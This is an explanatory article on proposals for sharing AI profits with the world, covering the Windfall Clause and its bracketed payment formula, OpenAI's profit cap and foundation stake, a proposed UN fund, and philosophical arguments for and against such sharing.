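# Sharing AI profits with the world: windfall clauses, profit caps, global funds and dividends

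## The proposals and the bargain they belong to

Proposals to share AI profits would pass part of the money earned from artificial intelligence to people outside the companies and countries that earn it. In one version, a company signs a contract years in advance to donate any extreme profits. Other versions would set up a United Nations fund, tax the companies by treaty, or pay a regular sum to every person alive. All of them respond to a worry about who gains from AI and who is harmed by it. A handful of *frontier developers*, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, could end up with much of the income that now goes to wages. Most of these companies are based in two *frontier states*, the United States and China. The people who lose work to AI systems, or suffer from accidents and misuse, could live anywhere.

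O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, trace part of the worry to the ownership of capital. Automation raises the return to those who own the machines, and few people own much of this capital. Within one country, a government can tax the owners and support people who lose their jobs. No authority can do the same across borders. A call-centre worker in Manila who loses her job to an American AI system has no claim on American tax revenue. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), add that automation could remove the advantage poorer countries now have in labour-intensive industries.

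Economists disagree about how much AI will change the economy, and the forecasts that Dennis and colleagues cite range from a modest rise in growth to automation so broad that paid work largely disappears. The proposals matter most towards the upper end of that range. If AI companies earn only ordinary profits in a competitive market, much of the gain will reach customers through lower prices, leaving little to redistribute.

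O'Keefe and colleagues therefore concentrate on *windfall profits*, which they define as profits that a firm could not earn without an AI breakthrough that transforms the economy. They measure these profits against *gross world product* (GWP), the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. On their proposed scale, a firm would owe small amounts once its annual profits passed 0.1% of GWP, and much larger amounts above 1%. GWP is now well above $100 trillion, so 1% of it is more than $1 trillion, a larger annual profit than any company has ever made.

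Governments outside the frontier states have taken up the complaint. At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, 128 of 194 statements mentioned AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026); four years earlier, only five delegations had raised it. Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, told the Security Council that new technologies must not reproduce the economic imbalances of previous decades, according to The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026). Two months later, at an AI safety summit in Barbados, the country's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*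 (2026). Wagner wanted a say in the rules and Mottley wanted the means to build AI at home, both of which are different from a share of the profits.

### Resources, access and money

Dennis and colleagues use the term *benefit sharing* for efforts to support and speed up international access to AI's economic or wider social benefits. They sort these efforts by what is shared.

A state or company can share the resources that go into AI, such as computing power, data, trained staff and knowledge of how to train a model. Participants at the Barbados summit, for example, proposed regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips on which most AI systems run. A company can instead share access to finished systems, through free models, subsidies or lower prices in poorer countries. Price is a barrier to access. Dennis and colleagues estimate that in January 2025 a $20 monthly subscription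 to ChatGPT Plus came to at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries. Finally, companies and governments can share the financial proceeds, as cash, company stock or grants from a common fund.

Resources help a country build its own AI, but they may also spread dangerous capabilities and even encourage racing, since a country that has nearly caught up has more reason to try to win. Access could be misused and does little for people without reliable electricity or internet. Access may also spread without any special effort. Clare, Manning and Dennis, in a summary also titled *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, point out that users in more than 150 countries have downloaded open-source models hundreds of millions of times.

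Sharing money differs from sharing access or resources. Cheap access spreads the use of AI but leaves the profits with the owners, so the question of whether to share them remains even where the market has spread the technology. Cash also lets recipients decide what they need, and transferring it does not hand over a working AI system. But it leaves a country as dependent on foreign technology as before, unless the country spends the money on chips and engineers, which brings back some of the risks of sharing resources.

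The proposals examined from here on concern money, though not always money alone. The UN fund, for example, would collect money and spend it on skills, data and computing power.

People who favour benefit sharing want different things from it. Some want faster development in poorer countries; Dennis and colleagues note that nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty. Others want those countries to control the technology their economies will depend on. Frontier states may want allies, customers, or wider acceptance of the safety standards they favour. Companies may have a motive too. *Democratising AI* (2023) observes that a pledge to share profits lets a developer demonstrate that it pursues AI for the common good.

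These aims conflict when payments come with conditions. A frontier state with strategic aims will want something in return for its money, but a country that seeks independence may see those terms as coercion. The idea of a bargain, in which one side pays and the other holds back, comes from the strategic motive and raises the same conflict.

### The nuclear precedent

The best-known bargain of this kind is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and lets the International Atomic Energy Agency check that its civil nuclear material stays in civil use. In return, the treaty affirms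 these members' right to peaceful nuclear energy, commits states with the technology to help them develop it, and requires all parties, including the five, to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Members receive no cash payment for forgoing nuclear weapons.

Researchers who design AI treaties borrow this exchange because they face a similar collective action problem. All states may be safer if nobody builds a dangerous system, but each may do even better if it continues while the others stop. Inspections and penalties can deter members from cheating, but they do nothing about states that never join. Those states need a reason to sign, and a country far behind the frontier may suspect that a safety agreement would keep it there.

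*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews treaty proposals published since 2023 and finds several inducements to join. Some proposals would pool talent in an international research laboratory. Others would distribute AI resources and technology to states behind the frontier, or let certified states trade in AI products while excluding uncertified states. President Emmanuel Macron of France argued for a version of the trade inducement in November 2026, saying that access to markets should depend on agreement to the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security (dpa-AFX, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*).

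That list of inducements omits cash. Dennis and colleagues include it, suggesting that frontier states could promise other states a portion of their financial windfalls, along with useful technologies, if those states refrain from risky development of their own. Money is worth considering because safe and dangerous uses are hard to separate in general-purpose AI. The nuclear bargain relies on a distinction between reactors and bombs, which has always been imperfect, but a similar distinction is harder to draw for a system that writes ordinary software and may also help to write malicious software. A treaty that rewarded abstention with the most capable systems could spread the dangerous capabilities it was meant to contain.

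Frontier states may not offer such a deal. American companies would supply much of the money, and the American government showed little interest in 2026 in the institutions that might collect it. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned the Security Council in September against any drift towards "global governance" of AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation. President Donald Trump has called the risks of AI a "hoax", The Straits Times reported, and a government that holds this view has no reason to pay others to avoid those risks.

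### The main schemes

Most of the schemes exist only on paper. The main exceptions come from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, which began as a non-profit. When it first took in investors, it capped what they could earn and assigned any excess to the non-profit. A restructuring in 2025 replaced that arrangement with a large shareholding for the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation (New York Times report, relayed in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion*, 2026). The foundation's shares and rights to shares were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, and it gave about $41 million in grants that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). In early 2025, Dennis and colleagues knew of no other company in the AI supply chain whose structure required it to distribute profits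 above a threshold.

The UN's proposed fund has a funding target and a name but does not exist yet. Secretary-General António Guterres set the target of $3 billion in February 2026, according to Anews' *UN chief calls for $3B global AI fund to support developing nations* (2026). By November, Radio Generation's *UN chief warns AI development is outpacing safety regulations* was calling it the Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building, while WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) still described it as something Guterres "had proposed".

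| Scheme | Payer | Trigger | Recipient | Legal force | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | A developer that has signed | Annual profits above a set share of GWP | A distributor, which spends the money for humanity's benefit | Contract; joining is voluntary, payment is then binding | Proposal, first published in 2019 |
| Profit cap | OpenAI's investors, who give up returns above a ceiling | Returns that exceed the ceiling | OpenAI's non-profit | The company's own structure | Ended with the 2025 restructuring |
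| Foundation stake | No separate payer; the value lies in OpenAI's shares | The foundation's decision to make grants | Causes that the foundation selects | Ownership of shares | In operation; about $167 billion held at the end of 2025 |
| UN fund | Donors, not yet named | None; the fund would depend on contributions | Developing countries, for skills, data and computing power | None yet | Proposal with a $3 billion target |
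| Compulsory levy | AI companies, through taxes or treaty charges | Profits or another base that the law defines | Foreign aid budgets or a common fund | Statute or treaty | Proposal |
| Global dividend | A public fund that owns AI shares, or the companies themselves | Dividends or profits | Individuals worldwide | Depends on the source of the money | Proposal |

In their basic form, none of these schemes makes payment depend on what the recipient does. Under the Windfall Clause, for instance, a firm that had grown extremely rich would pay out whether or not any country had held back from building AI. Such payments may be fair and may help poor people a great deal, but they give governments no reason to hold back. A nonproliferation bargain would need a condition on payment, a way to check compliance and a way to stop the money after a breach. Dividends paid to individuals are poorly suited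 to such a bargain, because suspending them would punish people for their government's decisions.

### What the money would have to achieve

Any of these schemes, with or without a condition, needs a credible promise, someone who can enforce it and a sum large enough to change behaviour.

A pledge's credibility depends on whether the payer will still want to honor it when the money is due. A company gives up little when it pledges profits that it will probably never earn. If it does earn them, the pledge becomes enormously expensive, and the company's owners will have a strong incentive to escape it. States can change their minds too. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country that has planned around promised benefits could end up more vulnerable than before if a frontier state withdraws them.

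Enforcement depends on what the other side can do if a firm refuses to pay. A contract gives a distributor grounds to sue, whereas an appeal for donations gives nobody a claim. Even with a contract, O'Keefe and colleagues worry that firms could use loopholes or strategic accounting to avoid payment. Whether a promise can be enforced overlaps with whether others believe it, but the two are not the same. A firm might honour an unenforceable pledge because it wants to protect its reputation, while a legally sound contract could still fail to convince a foreign government that an American court would send a vast sum abroad.

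The schemes differ greatly in size. The proposed UN fund would amount to less than 40 cents for each person alive. That may be a sensible sum for the fund's purpose of building basic skills, but it is hard to imagine a government giving up a strategic technology for it. In O'Keefe and colleagues' illustration, by contrast, a single firm would owe hundreds of billions of dollars a year. But such sums appear only after AI has transformed the economy, and a state or company would have to hold back before then, relying on a promise.

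*Restraint* means choosing not to build an AI system that one could build, or building it more slowly and safely. Profit-sharing would have to encourage restraint differently in companies and in states. With companies, the money comes from the developers whose behavior is supposed to change. Having to give away part of the prize makes winning a race less valuable, and giving some of it to the losers reduces the harm of losing. Both effects could weaken the temptation to cut corners on safety. With states, countries that continue to build would pay the governments that abstain. The payments would have to make up for lost income and for the danger of relying on a rival for a technology with military uses.

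Success with one group would not guarantee success with the other. Even if every American developer signed a Windfall Clause, a foreign government might still start its own programme. A treaty could also persuade a hundred states to stay out of frontier AI without slowing the race between developers in the United States and China.

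## Whether AI developers owe a share to the rest of the world

A company might share its profits because it owes the money, because it is generous, or because it wants something in return. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that developers owe something. Their central claim is that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from the invention and use of advanced technology, including people who had no direct part in making it. Both work at Google DeepMind, a frontier developer, but write in their own names.

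In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed forceps for difficult births and kept them secret for more than three generations. Other surgeons had nothing similar until 1723, when Jan Palfijn published a design. Volvo, by contrast, let other manufacturers use the three-point seat belt without paying royalties after its engineer Nils Bohlin invented it in 1959.

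The claim covers only technologies that are both transformational and beneficial, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh allow that AI might turn out not to qualify. Inventors may still earn more than other people, but they have no right to keep all the benefits. The benefits could be shared as free access, affordable products or redistributed profits, so even a reader who accepts the claim needs a further reason to demand a share of the profits. One such reason is that the market will not reach many people, since two billion still have no internet access.

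### The five arguments

The argument from human rights starts from the premise that everyone has a right to adequate food, health care, education and shelter, and that others have a duty to help people who cannot obtain them. If a technology is necessary for meeting these basic needs, or is the best feasible way to meet them, people in need have a claim to it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh concede that AI is not yet necessary in most cases, but they think this could change, partly because what counts as a decent minimum of health or education rises as technology advances.

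A more serious limit is that once everyone has enough, the argument gives nobody a claim to anything more, however rich the developers become. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that the claim still matters greatly in a world where one person in ten lives on less than $3 a day, and they rely on their other arguments for a claim beyond that point. They also think that technology often helps poor people more than money does, because foreign aid comes with conditions and distortions. That makes this a better argument for sharing access to the technology than for sharing profits.

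Beneficence, the duty to do good, has no such cap. The most demanding version of the argument from beneficence rests on act consequentialism, the theory that everyone must do whatever produces the best overall outcome. Many philosophers reject that theory as too demanding, so Gabriel and Kasirzadeh offer the milder premise that people who can do enormous good with little sacrifice should do it.

Frontier AI is expensive to build, however, and a company may not regard a vast donation as a minor cost. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that we should measure the cost against the good the donation would do. This makes the premise much more demanding, because giving up half one's income would then be a minor cost if the money saved enough lives. Critics of act consequentialism object to such demands. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that some philosophers count costs in absolute terms and that the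 question needs more work. Their case is easier to make for windfall profits, because a firm that earns them has probably recovered its investment many times over.

The argument from circumstances of birth is about luck. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times more likely to die before age five than a child born in a high-income country. If it is unjust for some people to be worse off than others through no fault of their own, then the fortunate should help to narrow the gap, and technology is a powerful way to do it. This claim lasts as long as the inequality does, however it arose. But it mainly supports sharing with people born in poor places, and gives little reason to share with a prosperous Norwegian.

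A sceptic can agree that the lottery of birth is unfair and still deny that anyone is obliged to correct it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh admit that defenders of the argument may have to insist, without further proof, that the obligation exists. They also consider why the remedy should be technology, when rich countries could instead transfer some of the wealth it creates. They answer that technology shapes people's opportunities for a long time, and that the transfers are not happening. Supporters of profit-sharing can welcome this second objection, since it favours sending money.

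Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also argue that AI developers build on what other people have made. Modern computing relies on the logic of Leibniz and Boole, publicly funded research and data from the internet. They call this inheritance the global tree of knowledge. They argue that science is a shared practice in which people who draw on the common stock should add to it. They also point to people who contribute today, such as miners of rare earths, teachers and the taxpayers who fund universities and power grids. In their view, fairness requires that all of these people get something back, and wages and taxes do not always repay them.

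This argument applies to more people than the poor, but it is hard to extend to everyone. A fisherman on a remote island may have contributed nothing to AI. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that nobody can trace individual contributions, so the best practical course is to make sure everyone benefits. They concede that a strictly universal claim may also require the premise that humanity owns the Earth's natural resources in common. The size of each share is also unsettled. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the public should recoup some of what it has spent on basic research and on educating engineers. But if shares depend on contribution, an American whose taxes paid for computer science departments has a larger claim than the fisherman does.

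The argument from global economic justice is about the rules of the world economy. Many philosophers think that members of a state owe one another a fair distribution of wealth and opportunity because the state organises their cooperation, coerces them and shapes their lives whether or not they agree. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh find the same features in global trade, finance and sanctions, and say the present rules often harm the poor, for instance by sheltering industries in rich countries. On this argument, everyone who takes part in an unjust system shares some responsibility for repairing it, and AI companies both gain from the system and have unusual power to help. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that this duty may fall first on wealthy states. The argument would be weaker if governments reformed the rules, since much of it is about repairing them.

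Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think that the arguments together support a universal claim to a share, though other considerations could outweigh it in a particular case. All the arguments imply that developers owe something, but they imply different recipients. Under the human-rights argument, the money would go to the poorest people until they had enough, while under the tree of knowledge argument, much of it might go to people who are already comfortable.

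### What a company may keep

Libertarians would reject most of this. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) defends an entitlement theory, under which people justly own what they acquired without wronging anyone and what others freely transferred to them. On this theory, a company that bought its chips, paid its engineers and sold its services to willing customers may keep the proceeds, even if they amount to a large part of the world's income.

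Nozick does accept one restriction, adapted from John Locke. Nobody may take an unowned thing as property if losing the use of it leaves others worse off, unless the owner compensates them. A traveller may not take over the only water hole in a desert and charge whatever he likes. But a medical researcher who makes a new drug from easily available chemicals may refuse to sell it except on his own terms, because he has not made the chemicals scarce and the drug would not exist without him. Nozick denies that a right to life is a right to whatever one needs to live, which contradicts the human-rights argument.

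An AI developer resembles the researcher more than the owner of the water hole, because training a model on a book leaves the book available to everyone else. Workers who lose income to AI systems are worse off, but Nozick does not count this kind of loss. In his view, a seller has no complaint when someone else competes with him by making the same product, so the call-centre worker in Manila would have no claim.

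Nozick's theory still allows some limits on what a developer may keep. He would limit how long patents last, because someone else would eventually have made the same discovery. Several companies are close to the frontier of AI, so by this reasoning any exclusive right to an AI technique should expire soon. Lehto (2026), in *A Point So Fundamental*, notes that it remains controversial whether libertarian theory supports intellectual property at all. It is also unclear what "worse off" means. The website Natural Rights Libertarian suggests that Nozick compares how people fare with how they would fare under other forms of ownership. If so, a critic could ask whether people would be better off if AI had been developed under some form of shared ownership.

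Cohen (1985), in *Nozick on Appropriation*, identifies the foundation of libertarianism as self-ownership, the idea that each person is the rightful owner of his own person and powers. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh object that owning oneself does not explain how one person's invention can oblige everyone else to keep away from it, especially when many people contributed. They also argue that AI developers are not covered by Nozick's view that people who passively benefit from a public good need not pay for it, because developers actively gathered public knowledge on an industrial scale and turned it into a product.

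Even if these replies fail, the objection applies only to compulsory schemes. As Gabriel and Kasirzadeh point out, Nozick's argument about public goods concerns what others may force people to pay. A company that refuses to share might still act wrongly. A libertarian could therefore accept the Windfall Clause, which firms sign freely, but oppose a tax that raised the same sum.

### Whether justice stops at the border

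Thomas Nagel objects on different grounds. According to The Rawlsian's *Nagel's Problem* (2005), he argues in *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005) that people owe one another distributive justice only within the political relations that a state creates. A state makes and enforces laws in its citizens' name, so it must be able to justify the resulting inequalities to them. No institution governs the world in this way, so Nagel thinks bargaining and humanitarian concern govern relations between states.

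Nagel does think that rich countries owe the poor something, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh quote his view that there is "some minimal concern we owe to fellow human beings threatened with starvation". His position is compatible with much of the human-rights argument and with the part of the beneficence argument that concerns severe hardship. It undermines the arguments from birth and from global economic justice, which call for fair shares as well as relief. It is less clear whether it undermines the tree of knowledge argument, because a debt to people whose work one has used does not obviously depend on sharing a government with them.

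Gabriel and Kasirzadeh disagree with Nagel about what makes an institution subject to demands of justice. For Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, it is enough that the world economy coordinates people, coerces them and affects them without their consent. Nagel requires an institution to exercise sovereign power in the name of the people it governs, which trade bodies do not do. His condition has the awkward implication that an institution could shape billions of lives and owe nobody fairness because it never claimed to represent them.

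Nagel also thinks global justice, if it comes, will probably follow the creation of powerful international bodies that lack legitimacy at first. An international authority with the power to tax AI companies might be such a body. On his view, duties of distributive justice could arise once it existed, but could not be the reason for creating it.

The statist and libertarian objections are hard to combine, because Nagel's position would let the United States tax its AI companies heavily for the benefit of Americans and Nozick's would not. *Indifference to the World* (2005), a libertarian article in the Mises Review, treats Nagel's article as a defence of John Rawls, the philosopher associated with fair shares and the welfare state, and rejects Rawls's starting point.

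### How much the public already receives

A developer might also reply that the public already gets most of the value. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in American business outside farming captured about 2.2% of the total surplus from innovation in the decades after the Second World War, according to *Who Gains from Innovation?*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. In his model, innovators capture 7% at first, and their share then shrinks. *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus, 2005) adds estimates for major industries and again finds that innovators keep only a tiny fraction. Cafe Hayek's *That's One Heckuva Rate of Return for 'the People'!* (2018), a letter to the Wall Street Journal, stresses that about 98% of the benefits go to the general public.

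Gabriel and Kasirzadeh can accept much of this. They allow that the ordinary spread of technology through markets may sometimes give people what developers owe them, and they cite Nordhaus's work on this point. But his estimate covers one country and treats the public as a single group, so it can't be used to work out how much of the surplus reached a farmer in Chad.

The estimate is also an average, and windfall profits would be exceptional. If a firm earned 1% of GWP from AI and this was 2.2% of the value it created, the total value would be about 45% of GWP. Even at the initial share of 7%, it would be about 14%. The comparison is rough because the 2.2% covers the whole life of an innovation, but it suggests that a firm with windfall profits would have either created a very large amount of value or kept a much larger share of it than innovators usually do.

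Investors have overestimated companies' share of the gains from new technology before. Between 1995 and 2000, the value of "new economy" companies rose by roughly $6 trillion. Nordhaus calculated that such a rise could make sense if the companies kept 90% of the surplus from a surge in productivity, far more than he estimated for business as a whole. If AI follows the historical pattern, windfall profits may never arrive and there will be little to share. A company that does earn them will have a weak case if it cites the historical average to argue against sharing them.

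### Who would have to pay

If the rest of the world has a claim, it might be against the firm, its shareholders or its home state. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh describe two ways to assign such duties. On an institutional account, the duty falls first on states and, if they fail, passes to others with the capacity to help. On an interactional account, the duty applies directly to everyone, including companies, although each has some discretion over how to fulfil it. They apply both accounts to "technologists", a group that includes engineers, executives, investors and policymakers.

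A firm's home state can tax it, but O'Keefe and colleagues warn that taxes mainly benefit the citizens of the state that collects them. A firm can send money abroad without waiting for its government. Its shareholders would bear much of the cost either way, and not all of them are rich. O'Keefe and colleagues note that corporate taxes also seem to burden workers to a lesser extent, and accept that the Windfall Clause is an imperfect way to reach wealthy shareholders. The firm is still the most practical place to start, since it holds the money before shareholders receive it. But if the duty is spread this widely, governments and companies may each wait for the other to act.

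### A debt, a gift or a price

If a developer owes the money as a matter of justice, the recipients can demand it, and the developer wrongs them by refusing. The developer also has no right to make them earn it, because it is already theirs. If the money is a gift, the developer can choose who receives it and how much to give, and nobody has a right to complain if it gives nothing. If the money is payment for something, the developer may stop paying if the other side fails to provide it.

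O'Keefe and colleagues present the Windfall Clause as a voluntary commitment and describe signing it as "supererogatory", meaning good but beyond what duty requires. This is part of its appeal to companies, because philanthropy earns more goodwill than paying taxes. But if Gabriel and Kasirzadeh are right, a signatory would be taking credit for paying some of what it already owed. O'Keefe and colleagues come close to that view themselves when they say that the benefits of the technology ought to be shared widely.

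Whether the share is owed also affects any bargain in which a frontier state pays another country to forgo frontier AI. The payer must be able to stop paying if the other country starts building it. But if the payer already owes that country's people a share of AI's benefits, withholding the share to win a concession would be like withholding wages until a worker agrees to an unrelated demand. The payment for restraint would have to come on top of the debt. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh do not put a figure on the debt, so it is hard to say where the debt ends and the payment for restraint begins. The case for making payments unconditional is strongest when they fund food or basic medicine.

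Nozick's theory counts against most claims on a developer's profits, but it offers some support for paying countries that are barred from building advanced AI. He holds that people who prohibit others from a risky activity must compensate them for the disadvantages the prohibition causes. He was writing about individuals, but a similar principle for states would require frontier states to compensate the countries they barred. A country that ignored the ban would not suffer those disadvantages, so it would lose its claim to compensation.

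## The Windfall Clause: when a firm pays and how much

The Windfall Clause gives a formula for what a signatory would pay. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the clause in *Superintelligence* (2014). In his version, shareholders would keep all of a firm's profits up to a very high ceiling, perhaps a trillion dollars a year, and everything above it would go to humanity. He thought a firm could adopt such a clause at almost no cost because it was so unlikely to reach the ceiling.

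Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute liked the idea but did little with it for some time because they were unsure whether directors could lawfully promise away their shareholders' money. Cullen O'Keefe studied the question as an intern there in 2018 and concluded that they could, as he recalls in the Future of Life Institute interview *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe* (2020). He and his colleagues published the full report in 2020. By then he worked at OpenAI, which had helped fund the report.

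### Why a firm might sign

Companies already give money away when they think it helps the business, and O'Keefe and colleagues expect the same motives to lead firms to sign the clause. Signing may win a firm goodwill from customers. It may also help the firm recruit, since AI researchers are scarce and some have protested against their employers' military and government contracts. In one study the report cites, firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than firms with a poor one. That gap may partly reflect which industries have bad reputations, so it is a weak guide to what an AI company would save on wages.

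Signing might also lower political risk, the risk that governments or activists will act against the firm. A government may hesitate to seize or heavily tax a company that has promised to share its profits with the public, and other countries that expect a share may object if it does. The Belgian mining company Union Minière made so much money from uranium for the atomic bomb that it feared criticism and nationalisation. In 1946 it offered the colonial government of the Belgian Congo a cheque for social welfare, worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 dollars. The governor declined it because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the company's profits.

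The clause could draw the same kind of attention to an AI company. Politicians may conclude that a firm which plans for profits of a trillion dollars expects to earn them, and may consider nationalising it. Signing the clause also doesn't guarantee that governments will tax the firm less. A commenter in *FHI Report*, an online discussion of the proposal, complained that the report presents the clause as a way to avoid future taxes while insisting that it does not obstruct them. O'Keefe replied that the clause cannot legally prevent a tax but probably makes one less likely.

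O'Keefe does not rely on commercial motives alone. He told the Future of Life Institute that much would depend on whether managers liked the idea and employees pushed for it.

### The formula

The windfall function works like an income tax with brackets. It takes a firm's annual profits before tax, including those of its subsidiaries, and expresses them as a percentage of GWP for that year. O'Keefe and colleagues offer these rates as an illustration and expect a final version to look different:

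| Annual profits as a share of GWP | Share owed of profits within the bracket | Total owed at the top of the bracket |
|---|---|---|
| 0% to 0.1% | 0% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | 0.009% of GWP |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | 1.809% of GWP |
| Above 10% | 50% | No fixed top |

A firm in the third bracket, with profits of *p* percent of GWP, owes 0.009 + 0.2 × (*p* − 1) percent of GWP. If its profits are 2% of GWP, it owes nothing on the first 0.1%, 1% of the next 0.9%, and 20% of the remaining 1%. That comes to 0.209% of GWP, or a little over a tenth of its profits.

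In the report's other example, a firm earns $5 trillion in 2060, when the world economy produces $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). The firm owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% on the next $2.412 trillion ($24.12 billion), and 20% on the last $2.32 trillion ($464 billion). The total is $488.12 billion for the year.

The 1% rate is about what a typical Fortune 500 company already gives to charity. The 20% rate is slightly below the American corporate tax rate, so a firm with windfall profits would in effect pay corporate tax twice, once to its government and once to the distributor. Firms will probably never reach the last bracket, because even with a high profit margin of 20%, a firm would need revenue equal to half of GWP.

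### Six tests for the function

O'Keefe and colleagues set out six properties that any windfall function should have. The first is *transparency*, meaning that outsiders should be able to tell whether a firm has paid. To check, they need only the firm's accounts and an estimate of gross world product from a body named in the contract, such as the World Bank. Simple brackets also help the public understand the promise, which matters if the firm is making it partly to earn goodwill.

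*Scale-sensitivity* means that what a firm owes should depend on the size of the world economy. In the 2060 example, a profit of $5 trillion is about 1.9% of GWP, and the firm owes $488 billion. In an economy of $117 trillion, roughly today's size, the same profit would be 4.3% of GWP, and the firm would owe about $777 billion. With a fixed dollar threshold, the firm would owe the same amount in both cases, and growth or inflation would gradually make ordinary large companies pay too.

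*Adequacy* means that the payments should be large enough to help with the problems that justify them. The $488 billion in the example is more than all American charitable giving in 2018, about $428 billion. But it is small compared with a worldwide loss of wages, and according to the report, governments would have to provide much of the help.

The 1% bracket is meant to secure what the report calls *pre-windfall commitment*. A firm with profits of exactly 1% of GWP owes only 0.009% of GWP, or about $24 billion in the 2060 example. By the time it owes hundreds of billions, it should have paid smaller amounts for several years. The distributor would have some practice spending the money, and the firm would find it harder to claim it had never meant to be bound.

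*Incentive alignment* means that a firm should always gain by earning more. Under the illustrative function, it keeps at least 50 cents of every extra dollar before tax. Bostrom's version fails this test because a firm at his ceiling would lose all of the next dollar and would do better to spend the money on itself. The illustrative function's rate on the next dollar still jumps from 1% to 20% when profits reach 1% of GWP, but the total bill does not jump. A firm that earns $1 billion more than the threshold owes $200 million on that extra $1 billion.

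The hardest test to pass is *competitiveness*, which requires that signing not put a firm at a serious disadvantage to rivals that have not signed. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that only a firm far ahead of its competitors would owe much. But investors decide where to put their money before they know which firm will win. If two developers seem equally likely to succeed, the one that has promised to give away 20% of its largest profits is worth less.

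A former equity analyst makes a related objection in *FHI Report*. If a project returns 20% before tax, corporate tax of about 25% and a 50% payment under the clause would reduce the return to 5%. He argues that this is too low to justify the risk, so the firm would drop the project and the world would lose whatever it would have produced. His example uses the rate for profits above 10% of GWP. At the 20% rate, the return would be 11%, which some firms would still accept. O'Keefe conceded that the clause would discourage some innovation and that the report had not dealt with the economic literature against taxing companies. He thought the benefits probably outweighed the lost innovation, though neither he nor the analyst estimated how much would be lost.

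### Which firms would pay today

O'Keefe and colleagues compared their brackets with company profits for 2018 and found that only the oil company Saudi Aramco had passed 0.1% of GWP, with profits of about $111 billion (0.129%). Apple came second with about $60 billion (0.07%). Apple's figure is after tax, while the function applies to profit before tax, but its pre-tax profit of about $73 billion was also below 0.1% of GWP.

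Technology firms have since crossed the threshold. The International Monetary Fund estimates GWP for 2025 at about $117 trillion, so a signatory would start to pay once its profits passed 0.1% of that, or $117 billion. Alphabet, Google's parent company, earned about $159 billion before tax in 2025. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, earned about $141 billion in the year to January 2026, and Apple earned about $133 billion in the year to September 2025. Under the illustrative function, Alphabet would owe about $420 million, Nvidia about $240 million and Apple about $160 million.

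These payments would be small for such companies. Before going public in 2004, Google promised roughly 1% of its equity and profits to charitable work, a larger commitment than the function would impose on Alphabet now. Alphabet's profits would have to grow more than sevenfold, to $1.17 trillion, before the 20% rate applied to any of them.

Passing the line is also weak evidence that AI has transformed the economy. The function counts all of a firm's profits, so an oil company could cross the line first, and Apple's profits from phones count as much as Nvidia's from AI chips. A version that counted only profits from AI would need a rule for separating them from the rest, and accountants could easily disagree about how much profit to attribute to AI when a search engine uses it to sell advertisements.

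### What it costs to sign

To estimate the cost of signing, O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a firm in 2019 with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060. The firm would owe $488.12 billion every year forever if it succeeded, and nothing if it failed.

Money due later is worth less than money due now, so each payment is reduced by 10% for every year between 2019 and the year it falls due. The payments from 2060 onwards then add up to $64.9 billion. The chance of having to make them is only 1%, so the expected cost is $649 million. For comparison, Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate cash donor of 2015, gave about $414 million in the same 2010 dollars.

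The report slightly understates the cost of signing because it multiplies by 0.9 for each year. A discount rate of 10% normally means dividing by 1.1, which gives an expected cost of about $1.08 billion, more than two and a half times Gilead's donations. A large technology company could still afford that, particularly as it would pay nothing for decades.

The estimate is far more sensitive to two of its other assumptions: how likely the firm is to succeed and how soon. This table uses the report's method and keeps the payment at $488 billion a year:

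| Chance of windfall profits | Payments start in 41 years | In 20 years | In 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.65 billion | $5.9 billion | $17 billion |
| 10% | $6.5 billion | $59 billion | $170 billion |
| 50% | $32 billion | $297 billion | $851 billion |

The payments would be smaller if the windfall came early, because the world economy would be smaller, but the pattern would be much the same. If a firm raised its estimate of the chance of a windfall from 1% in 2060 to 10% within a decade, its expected cost of signing would be about 260 times as high, and the gains in reputation or recruitment could not plausibly grow as much.

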